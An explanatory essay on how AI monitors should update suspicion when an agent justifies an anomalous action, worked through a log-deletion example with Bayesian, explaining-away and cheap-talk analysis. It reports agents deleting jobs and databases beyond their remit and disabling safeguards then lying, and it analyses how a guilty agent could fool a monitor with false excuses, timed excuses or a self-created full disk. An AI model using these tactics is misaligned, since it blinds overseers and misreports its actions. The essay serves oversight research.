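# How monitors should update when an AI system explains an anomalous action

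## A flagged action and the reason given for it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other programs, often for hours at a stretch. Organisations that use agents usually also have a monitor, which is a person or an AI model that reviews what another AI system does and decides whether to flag it. Language models explain themselves readily, so a flagged action often comes with a reason, and somebody has to decide how much that reason should count. Anthropic faced this question in 2026, after several of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It first reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but later conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

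Suppose an agent maintains a company's server and has been told to keep the website running. It deletes a directory of logs, the files that record what the server's users and programs have done. Nobody asked for the deletion, and agents in this job seldom delete logs. A monitor flags the deletion, which makes it an anomalous action, meaning one that is both flagged and rare or unexpected for the task. The agent says it deleted the logs because the disk was full.

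Freeing disk space is a good reason to delete old logs. A full disk can bring a server down, and old logs are among the first things an administrator would clear out. But intruders also delete logs to cover a break-in, and an agent that had done something against its instructions would have the same motive. The deletion may have destroyed the record that could have shown whether the agent had something to hide.

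*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, outside the company's logging and monitoring. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs (computations queued or running on the cluster). Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

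### What a monitor sees

How well a monitor can judge the agent's reason depends on what it can read. A full record would include the user's instructions, the agent's actions and messages, the server's responses, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. In the case of the logs, the most useful line would probably be the output of a disk-usage check just before the deletion. That output comes from the server, so it is corroboration, meaning evidence for an explanation from a source other than the system that gave the explanation.

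Some monitors see very little of this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic monitor that approves or blocks risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. It doesn't read the agent's prose or the results that tools return, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. On the log server, this monitor would see neither the agent's explanation that the disk was full nor any evidence of whether it was. Anthropic accepts such losses. For example, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A later version gets some of this missing information directly from the environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the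 classifier now sees the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

Other monitors do read the reasoning. Anthropic also has AI models review its staff's agents after the fact, and according to its April 2026 risk update, these models can see the agents' chain of thought. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside organisations testing its unreleased models watch the models' thinking along with their actions and network activity. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without the chain of thought, and found that it helped when an agent wrote openly about a hidden side task that left no trace in its commands. The study still used actions alone as its main setting, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what drove the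 agent.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Suspicion is the monitor's probability that the flagged action came from misbehaviour. AI monitors commonly express it as a suspicion score. *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, instructs its monitor to give a number from 0, for actions that fit the task, to 100, for actions that are highly suspicious and probably malicious, and warns it that harmless actions sometimes look suspicious. A score of 70 can be read as a 70% probability only after someone has checked how often actions with that score turned out to be bad. Whoever runs the monitor also picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any action that scores at or above it.

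Lowering the threshold for flagging an action reduces misses, which are harmful actions that go through, but produces more false alarms, which are flags on harmless actions. The two-step monitor in Claude Code illustrates this tradeoff. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A fast first filter blocks 8.5% of the harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second check of the actions the filter caught reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

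On the log server, a miss could let an agent that has covered its tracks keep its access. A false alarm does much less harm, perhaps taking a few minutes of somebody's attention, but false alarms add up. Claude Code users who review actions by hand approve 97% of requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests, apparently because people who see mostly harmless requests stop reading them. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, but that would not explain why they got worse as the session went on.

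Reviewers who check actions after the fact also have limited attention. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 1% of the internal traffic they read, a second stage filters out most of those flags, and researchers read on the order of 50 cases a week. Anthropic reports two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted cluster jobs en masse. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through this route, probably because the second stage focuses on more serious dangers. Anthropic also found that some human reviewers had dismissed valid flags about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. An explanation that helped separate real cases from false alarms would be very useful to reviewers.

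### Kinds of explanation, and what may lie behind them

A self-explanation is any reason the system gives for its own action, and its timing matters. The server agent might write in its chain of thought, before it acts, that the disk is 99% full and the logs are the easiest thing to clear. This reasoning comes early enough to have shaped the action, although Anthropic cautions that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. The agent might instead attach a short remark to the deletion command for whoever reads the record, and it may have decided on the deletion before writing that remark.

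The agent might instead give no reason until someone asks a follow-up question about an action it has taken or is about to take. An answer given after the deletion cannot have caused it. The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that a model often answered a general "What's going on?" differently from a pointed question about the same situation.

Any of these explanations can be plausible without being true. Reading a model's reasoning, or questioning it, depends on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly, and either condition can fail. When the agent says it deleted the logs because the disk was full, it may be telling the truth. It may also be lying to hide something it had done earlier, having either invented the disk problem or used a disk that happened to be full as an excuse. Or it may be sincere but wrong. It may have mistaken another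 disk's usage figure for this one's, or the disk may have been full but something else triggered the deletion, and the agent is only guessing at why it acted.

From outside, a lie and a sincere error can look the same. In 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a user's database and then told the user that a rollback would not work. The user recovered the data by hand and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was more certain about its own agents, disclosing that they had disabled safeguards and then lied about it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026).

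A true explanation does not always excuse the action. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, make an honest mistake about what the action will affect, be hijacked by planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic was not seeing the last of these in practice when it drew up the list. An agent that clears a disk without asking because the disk is full has been overeager, even if the disk really was full.

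Claude Code's monitor treats all four causes alike, which is enough for a monitor that only blocks commands. One that assigns a level of suspicion also needs a definition of misbehaviour. In the log server example, misbehaviour means that the agent deleted the logs to get rid of what they recorded, whether for its own ends or because it was following a planted instruction. Under this definition, overeagerness and honest error are innocent causes, even if the server's owner would have wanted to be asked first.

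### Prior odds, likelihood ratio, posterior odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the monitor needs to know. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the agent misbehaved divided by the probability that it did not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of misbehavior are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the system misbehaved, divided by how probable it is if the system did not. A ratio above 1 raises suspicion, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

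The flag itself is the first piece of evidence. A monitor with the Claude Code monitor's error rates would flag 83% of bad actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 208. Suppose that one action in 500 is misbehaviour, which makes the prior odds 1 to 499. After a flag, the odds are about 0.42, a probability of 29%. Equivalently, of 100,000 actions, 200 are bad, and the monitor flags 166 of them along with 399 of the 99,800 harmless ones.

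The 29% is only an illustration, because the one in 500 figure is invented and the 83% comes from just 52 cases, which involved overreach rather than concealment. But whenever misbehaviour is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the monitor is accurate.

The agent's explanation is the next piece of evidence, and the 0.42 now serves as the prior odds. How much the odds change, and in which direction, depends on how often an agent that had misbehaved would say that the disk was full, compared with how often an innocent one would.

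### Lower, ignore or raise

One view is that the explanation should lower suspicion, because an agent with a good reason can usually state it, while an agent without one has to find an explanation that fits everything the monitor might check. If innocent agents in this position would cite a full disk 90% of the time and guilty ones 30%, the likelihood ratio of guilt to innocence is one third, and suspicion drops from 29% to 12%.

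Others would ignore the explanation, because a guilty agent can write the same words as easily as an innocent one. If both would write them 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and suspicion stays at 29%. The Claude Code monitor also ignores explanations, but for a partly different reason. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call". The concern is partly that the monitor may give an explanation too much weight, which does harm even when the explanation is informative. The classifier did worse on the cases of overreach when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the tool results. However, the test added both at once and made the transcript longer, so it does not show how much of the decline was due to the explanations.

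An explanation could also be grounds for more suspicion. Routine work needs no defence, so an agent that argues for a strange action may be answering an objection it has already considered. Suppose that guilty agents would volunteer the remark about the disk 60% of the time, and that innocent agents, most of which would clear the space without comment, would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and suspicion rises from 30% to 56%. This depends heavily on the agent's habits. An agent that comments on every command would have commented on this one whether or not it was guilty, so the mere presence of a remark should not make the monitor more suspicious.

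## How an innocent cause lowers suspicion, and what an unchecked claim of one is worth

The calculations so far updated the monitor's suspicion directly on the agent's words. But the agent's remark that the disk was full matters mostly as evidence about whether it was. If it was, the deletion has an innocent cause, and the monitor has less need to assume a guilty one. It helps to start with a monitor that knows for certain whether the disk was full, whatever the agent has said.

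### One deletion with two possible causes

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, give the example of a patient whose cough could come from flu or asthma. The cough makes both illnesses more likely, and flu becomes more likely still if the patient turns out not to have asthma. But if the patient has a history of asthma, that can account for the cough, so flu becomes less likely than the cough alone suggested. This effect, in which learning that one cause of an event was present lowers the probability of another, is called explaining away.

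The computer scientist Judea Pearl analysed the pattern in 1988 with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. The network for the log server has two causes, M (the agent has something to hide in the logs) and C (the disk is full), and one effect, A (the agent deletes the logs). Arrows run from M and C to A, but no arrow joins M and C, so until someone learns of the deletion, a full disk is no evidence about whether the agent has something to hide.

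Suppose that M holds 1% of the time and C 5% of the time. These figures replace the earlier ones and are also illustrative. The table covers 100,000 occasions on which the agent could have deleted the logs.

| Situation | Occasions | Chance of deletion | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to hide, disk full | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Something to hide, disk not full | 950 | 0.2 | 190 |
| Nothing to hide, disk full | 4,950 | 0.5 | 2,475 |
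| Nothing to hide, disk not full | 94,050 | 0.001 | 94 |

The agent deletes the logs 2,789 times and has something to hide in 220 of those cases, so the deletion alone raises suspicion from 1% to 7.9%. If the monitor then confirms that the disk was full, 2,505 cases remain. The agent has something to hide in 30 of them, so suspicion falls to 1.2%. If the monitor instead finds that the disk had plenty of space, 284 cases remain. The agent has something to hide in 190 of them, so suspicion rises to 67%.

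The 1.2% is slightly too high because it counts all 30 guilty deletions on a full disk as misbehaviour, when some of them would have happened anyway to free space.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers and shows where they come from. The prior odds of M are 1 to 99. The monitor multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of a deletion, given the state of the disk:

disk full: 1/99 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.012, a probability of 1.2%

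disk not full: 1/99 × 0.2/0.001 = 2.02, a probability of 67%

When the disk is full, innocent agents delete logs nearly as often as guilty ones, so the deletion hardly counts against the agent. A guilty agent is 200 times as likely as an innocent one to delete logs when the disk has free space. The 7.9% is the average of the probabilities of guilt in these two cases, weighted by the 90% chance that the disk was full, given the deletion. Before checking the disk, a monitor should therefore expect a 90% chance that the check will lower suspicion and a 10% chance that it will raise it steeply.

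The state of the disk is evidence about the agent's guilt only because the agent deleted the logs. If the agent had left them alone, the monitor would learn nothing about the agent from the disk, because a guilty agent is 0.8 times as likely as an innocent one to leave the logs alone, whether the disk is full or empty.

How far suspicion falls also depends on how often the innocent cause produces the action. According to Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, confirming a cause that always produces its effect returns the probability of the other causes to its starting value, here 1%. Confirming a weaker cause leaves more suspicion. Suppose that innocent agents with a full disk nearly always clear temporary files instead, and delete logs only 2% of the time. A deletion then raises suspicion to 51%, and confirming that the disk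 was full lowers it only to about 10%. The excuse is as true as before and may sound as sensible, but it accounts for less of the suspicion because innocent agents seldom delete logs for that reason.

### When a true excuse does not help

Explaining away is common but not universal. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, showed that confirming one cause can also make another more likely, and that the direction depends on how the two causes interact. The condition they gave follows from the two lines of arithmetic above. A full disk lowers suspicion if the deletion is weaker evidence of guilt on a full disk than on one with space. In symbols, with "not" marking an absent cause:

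P(A | M, C) × P(A | not M, not C) < P(A | M, not C) × P(A | not M, C)

For the log server, the left side is 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the condition holds easily. If the two sides were equal, the state of the disk would make no difference to suspicion, and if the left side were larger, a full disk would raise it. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) prove that this is exactly the right condition when the causes are independent of each other and someone has observed the effect.

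Causes that work separately always satisfy this condition. The usual model of such causes is the noisy-OR, in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if every cause fails to produce it. The log server fits this model almost perfectly. A guilty motive fails to produce a deletion 80% of the time and a full disk fails 50% of the time, so when both are present, both fail 40% of the time. The chance of a deletion is therefore the 0.6 in the table.

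The condition fails when neither cause can produce the effect without the other. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke may mean that something flammable has met a source of ignition. Someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect an ignition source, because the material could not have caught fire without one.

A misbehaving agent can put itself in a similar position by waiting for an excuse. Suppose it always deletes the logs when the disk is full, and otherwise deletes them no more often than an innocent agent would. The left side of the condition is now 1 × 0.001 and the right side is 0.001 × 0.5, so the inequality reverses. Suspicion after a deletion is 1.9%. Confirming that the disk was full raises it to 2.0%, and finding that it was not full lowers it to 1.0%, the level before the deletion. The rise is tiny, and the more important change is that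 the deletion itself is now weak evidence, because the agent's extra deletions happen only when innocent agents often delete logs too. Confirming the excuse more thoroughly will not expose an agent like this, so a monitor would need other evidence, such as what the deleted logs contained.

An agent might also create the excuse. The derivation assumes that M and C are independent, but they may not be, because an agent that can write to a disk can fill it. Suppose that guilty agents arrange for the disk to be full 90% of the time and the rest of the table is unchanged. A deletion then puts suspicion at 17.9%, and confirming that the disk was full doesn't change it. Cruz and colleagues make the same point with disease-carrying mosquitoes. A bite from one species normally explains the illness and makes a bite from another species less likely. But if the two species rarely bite and nearly always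 bite together, evidence of one bite can make the other more likely. So it matters whether the log server's disk filled up from a month of ordinary traffic, which is an independent cause, or from a large file that the agent wrote an hour earlier.

A cause that nobody has considered can also change whether confirming an innocent cause lowers suspicion. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give an example with three possible causes of an observed effect. If the third cause is known to be present, or known to be absent, confirming the first makes the second less likely. But if the third is unknown and has an even chance of being present, confirming the first makes the second more likely. Averaged over the unknown cause, the probability of the effect is 0.99 with both of the other causes, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.3 with neither, and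 the second cause becomes more likely because 0.99 × 0.3 is greater than 0.5 × 0.5. Druzdzel and Henrion also prove that this never happens in a noisy-OR, where each cause acts on its own. A monitor therefore needs to worry less about hidden causes of that kind, such as a scheduled clean-up that sometimes removes logs, than about hidden conditions that change how the other causes work.

All of this assumes the monitor knows that the agent deleted the logs. If it has only indirect signs of a deletion, such as a gap in a report that draws on the logs, the same changes occur but are smaller, as long as the causes act separately.

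### The disk and the statement about the disk

Most monitors learn only that the agent says the disk was full. In the network, this statement is a separate event with arrows from both causes. The arrow from C is there because agents often mention a full disk when there is one. The arrow from M is there because an agent with something to hide has a motive to mention one whether or not the disk is full.

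Suppose that when the disk is full, an agent that has deleted the logs has a 95% chance of saying so, whether or not it has misbehaved. When the disk is not full, a misbehaving agent has a 90% chance of claiming that it was, and a well-behaved one has a 5% chance of claiming this by mistake.

| What the monitor learns after the deletion | Suspicion |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 7.9% |
| The disk was full | 1.2% |
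| The disk was not full | 67% |
| The agent says that the disk was full, and nobody checks | 7.8% |
| The agent says so, and a check confirms it | 1.2% |
| The agent says so, and a check refutes it | 97% |

The unchecked statement lowers suspicion by a tenth of a percentage point, because agents that have deleted the logs make it about equally often whether they are misbehaving (90.7% of the time) or well-behaved (91.7%). The likelihood ratio is 0.99. If the agent gave some other reason, or none, suspicion would be 8.8%, which is also little changed.

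The statement barely changes suspicion because it has two effects that nearly cancel. It raises the probability that the disk was full from 90% to 93%, and a full disk lowers suspicion. But it also makes guilt much more likely if the disk was not full, because almost all the false claims come from misbehaving agents. Of the 2,789 deletions in the table, agents would follow 2,555 with the claim that the disk was full. About 176 of those claims would be false, and misbehaving agents would make 171 of the false ones.

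A monitor that treats the statement as fact will put suspicion at 1.2%, less than a sixth of what it should be. A subtler mistake is to use the statement only to update the probability of a full disk, and then to update suspicion from that. This gives 5.7%, the average of 1.2% and 67% weighted by the 93% chance that the disk is full and the 7% chance that it isn't. That calculation allows for the chance that the claim is false but ignores that a misbehaving system is more likely to make a false claim.

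The Claude Code monitor, which never reads the agent's prose, would lose almost nothing here by ignoring the remark, unless someone later checked the disk. If the check found free space, suspicion would be 67% if the agent had said nothing and 97% if it had claimed the disk was full. A specific claim is therefore useful even when it shouldn't yet change anyone's mind, because a later check that contradicts it is stronger evidence of guilt. If the check confirms that the disk was full, the remark adds nothing, because guilty and innocent agents were equally likely to make it.

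### Which assumptions matter

The statement is such weak evidence because misbehaving agents are assumed to lie 90% of the time. If they falsely claimed a full disk only 5% of the time, as well-behaved agents do, the unchecked statement would lower suspicion to 1.6%, nearly as far as the fact itself. At 50%, suspicion would fall to 5.0%. If they always made the claim, suspicion would rise slightly, to 8.5%. A monitor that has no idea how readily guilty agents lie can't tell where in this range its suspicion should be, however good the explanation sounds.

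The excuse can also count clearly against the agent. Suppose that misbehaving agents volunteer it 90% of the time whether or not it is true, while well-behaved agents with a full disk mention it only half the time. The excuse then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and raises suspicion from 7.9% to about 14%. For it to lower suspicion, well-behaved agents would have to mention a full disk at least 93% of the time. The rise in suspicion has little to do with whether the excuse is true. If a check confirms it, suspicion falls to 2.1%, a little above the 1.2% for a full disk that the agent did not mention.

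These are habits of particular systems, and a monitor could measure some of them. It could count how often well-behaved agents on routine work explain a deletion without being asked. The same rate is harder to measure for misbehaving agents, because that requires a set of cases of known misbehavior.

The table's figure of 97% suspicion after a refuted claim depends on the doubtful assumption that only 5% of innocent agents would falsely say the disk was full. Few well-behaved agents would say this after looking at a disk with free space, but the relevant agents have already deleted the logs for no good reason. Some of them did so because they misread the disk, and they would sincerely give the wrong reason. If half of these innocent agents would make the false claim, suspicion after it is refuted is 78%. If 90% would, suspicion is 67%, the same as after discovering that the disk had space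 and before considering the claim. An unchecked claim changes suspicion by about the same amount in all of these cases, because innocent agents so rarely delete logs when the disk has space.

Suspicion also depends on the chance that an innocent agent deletes logs for some unlisted reason, which the table sets at 0.001. If it were 0.01, a disk with free space would put suspicion at 17% rather than 67%, because many more innocent deletions would lack the obvious cause. A full disk would still bring suspicion down to 1.2%. Ruling out one innocent cause is strong evidence of guilt only if the monitor has good reason to think there are few others.

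### Whether people explain away enough

People reviewing an agent's actions will rarely do these calculations, so it matters whether their judgement moves in roughly the right way. Psychologists have tested this with material in which nobody has a motive to lie. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists failures to explain away among three established errors in human causal reasoning.

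Rottman and Hastie gave people nearly ideal conditions. They showed 51 University of Chicago students 32 cases, each listing three body measurements, such as water, protein and fructose absorption, as high or low. In the part that tested explaining away, two of the measurements could each cause the third to be high. Each cause was present half the time and, when present, produced the effect half the time. There were no other causes. The students then estimated how many of 20 new people would have one of the causes, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer on top of their hourly pay.

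| What the students knew | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is present | 71% | 59% |
| The effect and the other cause are present | 60% | 70% |
| The effect is present, the other cause is absent | 100% | 69% |

Learning that the other cause was present raised the students' estimates by 11 points, when it should have lowered them by 11. In the bottom row, one of the only two possible causes was ruled out, so the other must have been present, yet the average answer was 69%. The students did somewhat better in another version of the study with more extreme probabilities, but still explained away too little.

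Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, removed most of the remaining difficulties. They told 197 people about coins tossed in separate rooms and a light that comes on if at least one coin lands heads. They stated the probabilities, and most participants understood that one coin has no influence on another. The group that did best had two coins, the first with a 20% chance of heads and the second with a 10% chance. Once the light was on, learning that the first coin had landed heads should have lowered the group's estimate of the probability of heads for the second by 26 points, but lowered it by 11. Learning that the second had landed heads should have lowered the estimate for the first by 51 points, but lowered it by 14. The estimate for the second coin should have been 90 points higher when the first had landed tails than when it had landed heads, but was 46 points higher.

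Among people given two fair coins, 76% never changed their estimates. Liefgreen and colleagues suspect that many participants thought the question was about the coin's general tendency to land heads, which the light doesn't affect, rather than the result of this particular toss. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent by reasoning that it almost never misbehaves, even though the deletion under review may be one of the exceptions.

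People in the coin study did better when causes were rare, which is mildly encouraging because misbehaviour and full disks are both rare. But suppose reviewers of the log server made only half the required change. On learning that the disk was full, they would lower their estimate of the chance of misbehaviour from 7.9% to about 4.5%, when the correct answer is 1.2%. On learning that it was not full, they would raise their estimate to about 37%, when the correct answer is 67%. The first error would make them somewhat too cautious, but the second could let an agent that had covered its tracks carry on. This is an extrapolation from studies of coins and body chemistry, and people who review agents professionally may do better.

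Some of the shortfall may be reasonable. Cruz and colleagues asked people about the fictional mosquitoes without saying how the bites combine to cause illness. They concluded that people may explain away less when they assume that the causes strengthen each other, and when the correct change seems too small to be worth making. Someone who believes that a misbehaving agent would wait until an innocent explanation was available is right to find a full disk less reassuring than a noisy-OR model implies.

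Studies of longer chains of evidence have had mixed results. Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have a cold or an allergy to cats. Small paw-prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which makes the cold less likely. Then a small dog barks next door. The dog could explain the paw-prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the cold more likely again. Most people got these directions right with little trouble. But when Liefgreen and colleagues built a similar chain from three coins and two lights, only 4% of one group and 8% of another answered every question about direction correctly, which is no better than guessing.

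A monitor has to reason through the same kind of chain when something undermines the evidence for an excuse. Suppose a disk alarm supports the agent's claim that the disk was full, but the monitor then learns of a fault that could equally well have set off the alarm. A full disk is now less likely, so suspicion should go back up. The contrast between the two studies hints that reviewers would follow this reasoning more easily as a story about a server than as a list of probabilities.

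### Language models on the same problems

Many monitors are language models, and they seem to err in the opposite direction from people. An early comparison of four models, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), was inconclusive. GPT-4o explained away more strongly than the other models, while Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not explain away at all, possibly because they treated the causes as tending to occur together. The pattern was clearer in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), which tested more models and found that 27 of 30 explained away, 24 of them more than people do.

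Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same 11 problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The students' estimate for one cause was only about 10 points lower when the other cause was present than when it was absent. For most models, the difference was much larger. This does not prove that the models were more accurate, because the problems did not give the base rates or the strengths of the causes and so had no correct answers.

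The team also fitted a noisy-OR to each model's answers to estimate how much weight the model gave to causes the problem had not mentioned. Most models gave such causes less weight than people did and treated the stated causes as closer to sufficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored near the measure's limit in this direction.

That may be sensible in a puzzle that lists every cause, but a server has causes that nobody has listed. A monitor that reasoned this way about the log deletion would set the chance of an unexplained innocent deletion at zero. If it then found free space on the disk, it would be certain that the agent was guilty, whereas the table gives 67%, or 17% if unlisted innocent reasons are ten times as common. If it confirmed that the disk was full, it would treat that as a complete explanation and return its suspicion to exactly 1%.

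When Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant text to the problems, either filler sentences or facts from one of the other stories, explaining away weakened in many of the models. Letting the models reason step by step before answering largely restored it. An agent's transcript usually contains far more irrelevant material than these prompts did, so a monitor that has to give its score without reasoning first may fail to connect the state of the disk with the deletion.

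## When the speaker would offer a good reason either way

The calculation assumed that guilty agents would claim the disk was full about as readily as innocent ones, so the unchecked claim barely changed the monitor's suspicion. Whether guilty agents would do this depends on what they want and what they could prove. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for salesmen, advisers and job applicants, and much of what they found applies to an agent that wants a monitor to believe it.

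### Cheap talk

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. In one, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, which economists call cheap talk, they can say anything without penalty. An agent's remark about the disk is cheap talk until somebody can check it.

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and takes this into account when interpreting the message. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' interests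 become more similar.

Suppose an agent must ask the owner for permission to delete logs. The agent knows the right share to delete, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, but it always wants to delete 10 percentage points more than the owner would. If the owner trusted exact figures, the agent would add 10 points to each request. The owner would learn to subtract 10, the agent would add 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. But the agent can still credibly say "a little" when the right share is below 30% and "a lot" when it is above. The owner then allows 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. When the right share is exactly 30%, the agent wants to delete 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers "a little" when the right share is lower and "a lot" when it is higher.

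The dividing line falls at 50% minus twice the agent's bias, so it reaches zero when the bias is 25 points. If the bias is larger, the only equilibrium is one in which the owner learns nothing from what the agent says. *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, a tutorial on the model, calls this the babbling equilibrium.

An agent with something to hide has a more extreme conflict of interest, because it wants the monitor to clear it whatever the truth is. An innocent agent also wants to be cleared. If one statement lowered suspicion more than any other, both kinds of agent would make it, and it would no longer help the monitor tell them apart.

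People seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which senders revealed less when their interests differed from the receiver's, as predicted, but consistently revealed more than predicted. An AI system could have a similar reluctance to lie, and its statements would then carry some information, but the monitor would need evidence that this particular system has that reluctance.

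### Proof, and the failure to show it

Speakers who can prove what they say face a different problem. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman can report or conceal each of several facts about a product but cannot misreport any, perhaps because the buyer could ask for a demonstration. The buyer assumes that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

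The same logic applies to agents that can attach a disk reading to their explanations. Suppose the possible readings are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% full, and a fuller disk is a better excuse. An agent with a reading of 99% will attach it. The monitor can then infer that an agent that attaches no reading has 90% at most, so an agent with 90% does better to attach its reading than to let the monitor assume a lower one. The same is then true for 80%, and after that for 70%. Only an agent with 60% has nothing to gain from attaching its reading, so the monitor can infer that a missing reading means 60%.

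Proof helps only if it is hard to fake. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines a verifiable information game as one in which each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. A disk reading that the agent could have edited is not such a signal, because an agent lying about a full disk could produce it too. Even a genuine reading shows only that the disk was full, not that the agent acted for that reason.

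Silence is strong evidence against a speaker only if the speaker had information to disclose. Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing information. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the pressure to disclose breaks down when the listener doesn't know whether the speaker had the information.

Suppose a flagged agent has a 10% chance of being guilty, guilty agents never have a helpful reading of their action, and innocent agents always give one if they have it. If 90% of innocent agents have a helpful reading, a guilty agent is ten times as likely as an innocent one to give none, so a missing reading raises the probability of guilt to 53%. If only 20% have one, a guilty agent is 1.25 times as likely to give none, and the probability rises to 12%.

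A monitor is often better placed than Milgrom's buyer, because the transcript may show whether the agent checked the disk before deleting the logs. If it did, even a monitor that sees only the agent's commands could tell that the agent had a disk reading it could have mentioned.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of those. A reviewer who reads an agent's summary of a six-hour session is in a similar position. Three reassuring facts are weak evidence if the agent picked them from hundreds of events, because a session in which it misbehaved would probably contain three reassuring facts too.

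### When a weak reason makes things worse

An agent may give a reason that is true and mildly favourable but much weaker than the monitor expected. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested the effect of such reasons on 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read a fictional application to study mathematics and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept the applicant. Some then read a reference that mentioned only his punctuality and smart appearance.

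The students' ratings fell when the reference came from James's mathematics teacher, but did not change reliably when the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term. The remark about punctuality raised the ratings slightly when the teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability at length.

The teacher would have known whether James was good at mathematics and would have wanted to mention it, so the omission was the real evidence. Harris and colleagues put this into Bayes' rule by treating "no mention" as a piece of evidence in its own right. It lowers belief in a claim when

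P(no mention | claim true) < P(no mention | claim false)

Of the 62 students who read only the weak reference, 58 gave probabilities that fitted this condition, and none of the other four showed the effect. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) developed the same account in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, in which the fall comes from an inference about critical missing evidence.

Suppose an agent on the log server checks the disk, deletes the logs and then says only that they were old. If 10% of innocent agents and 60% of guilty ones would give this explanation, the likelihood ratio is 6 and suspicion rises from 10% to 40%. The age of the logs is a good reason to delete them, but most innocent agents would have had a better one. An agent with no access to disk readings is more like the tutor, and the same explanation should not count against it.

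People differ in what they expect from a speaker. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, were on average longer or shorter than 5 inches. A contestant whom they knew to want a particular answer showed them one stick. A 6-inch stick slightly favours "longer" if the contestant picked it at random. But if the contestant wanted them to answer "longer" and showed the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably about 4.

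Two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average judgement moved against the contestant, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1. A monitor should therefore find out how a system normally explains its actions before counting a thin explanation against it, because some agents give one-line reasons for everything.

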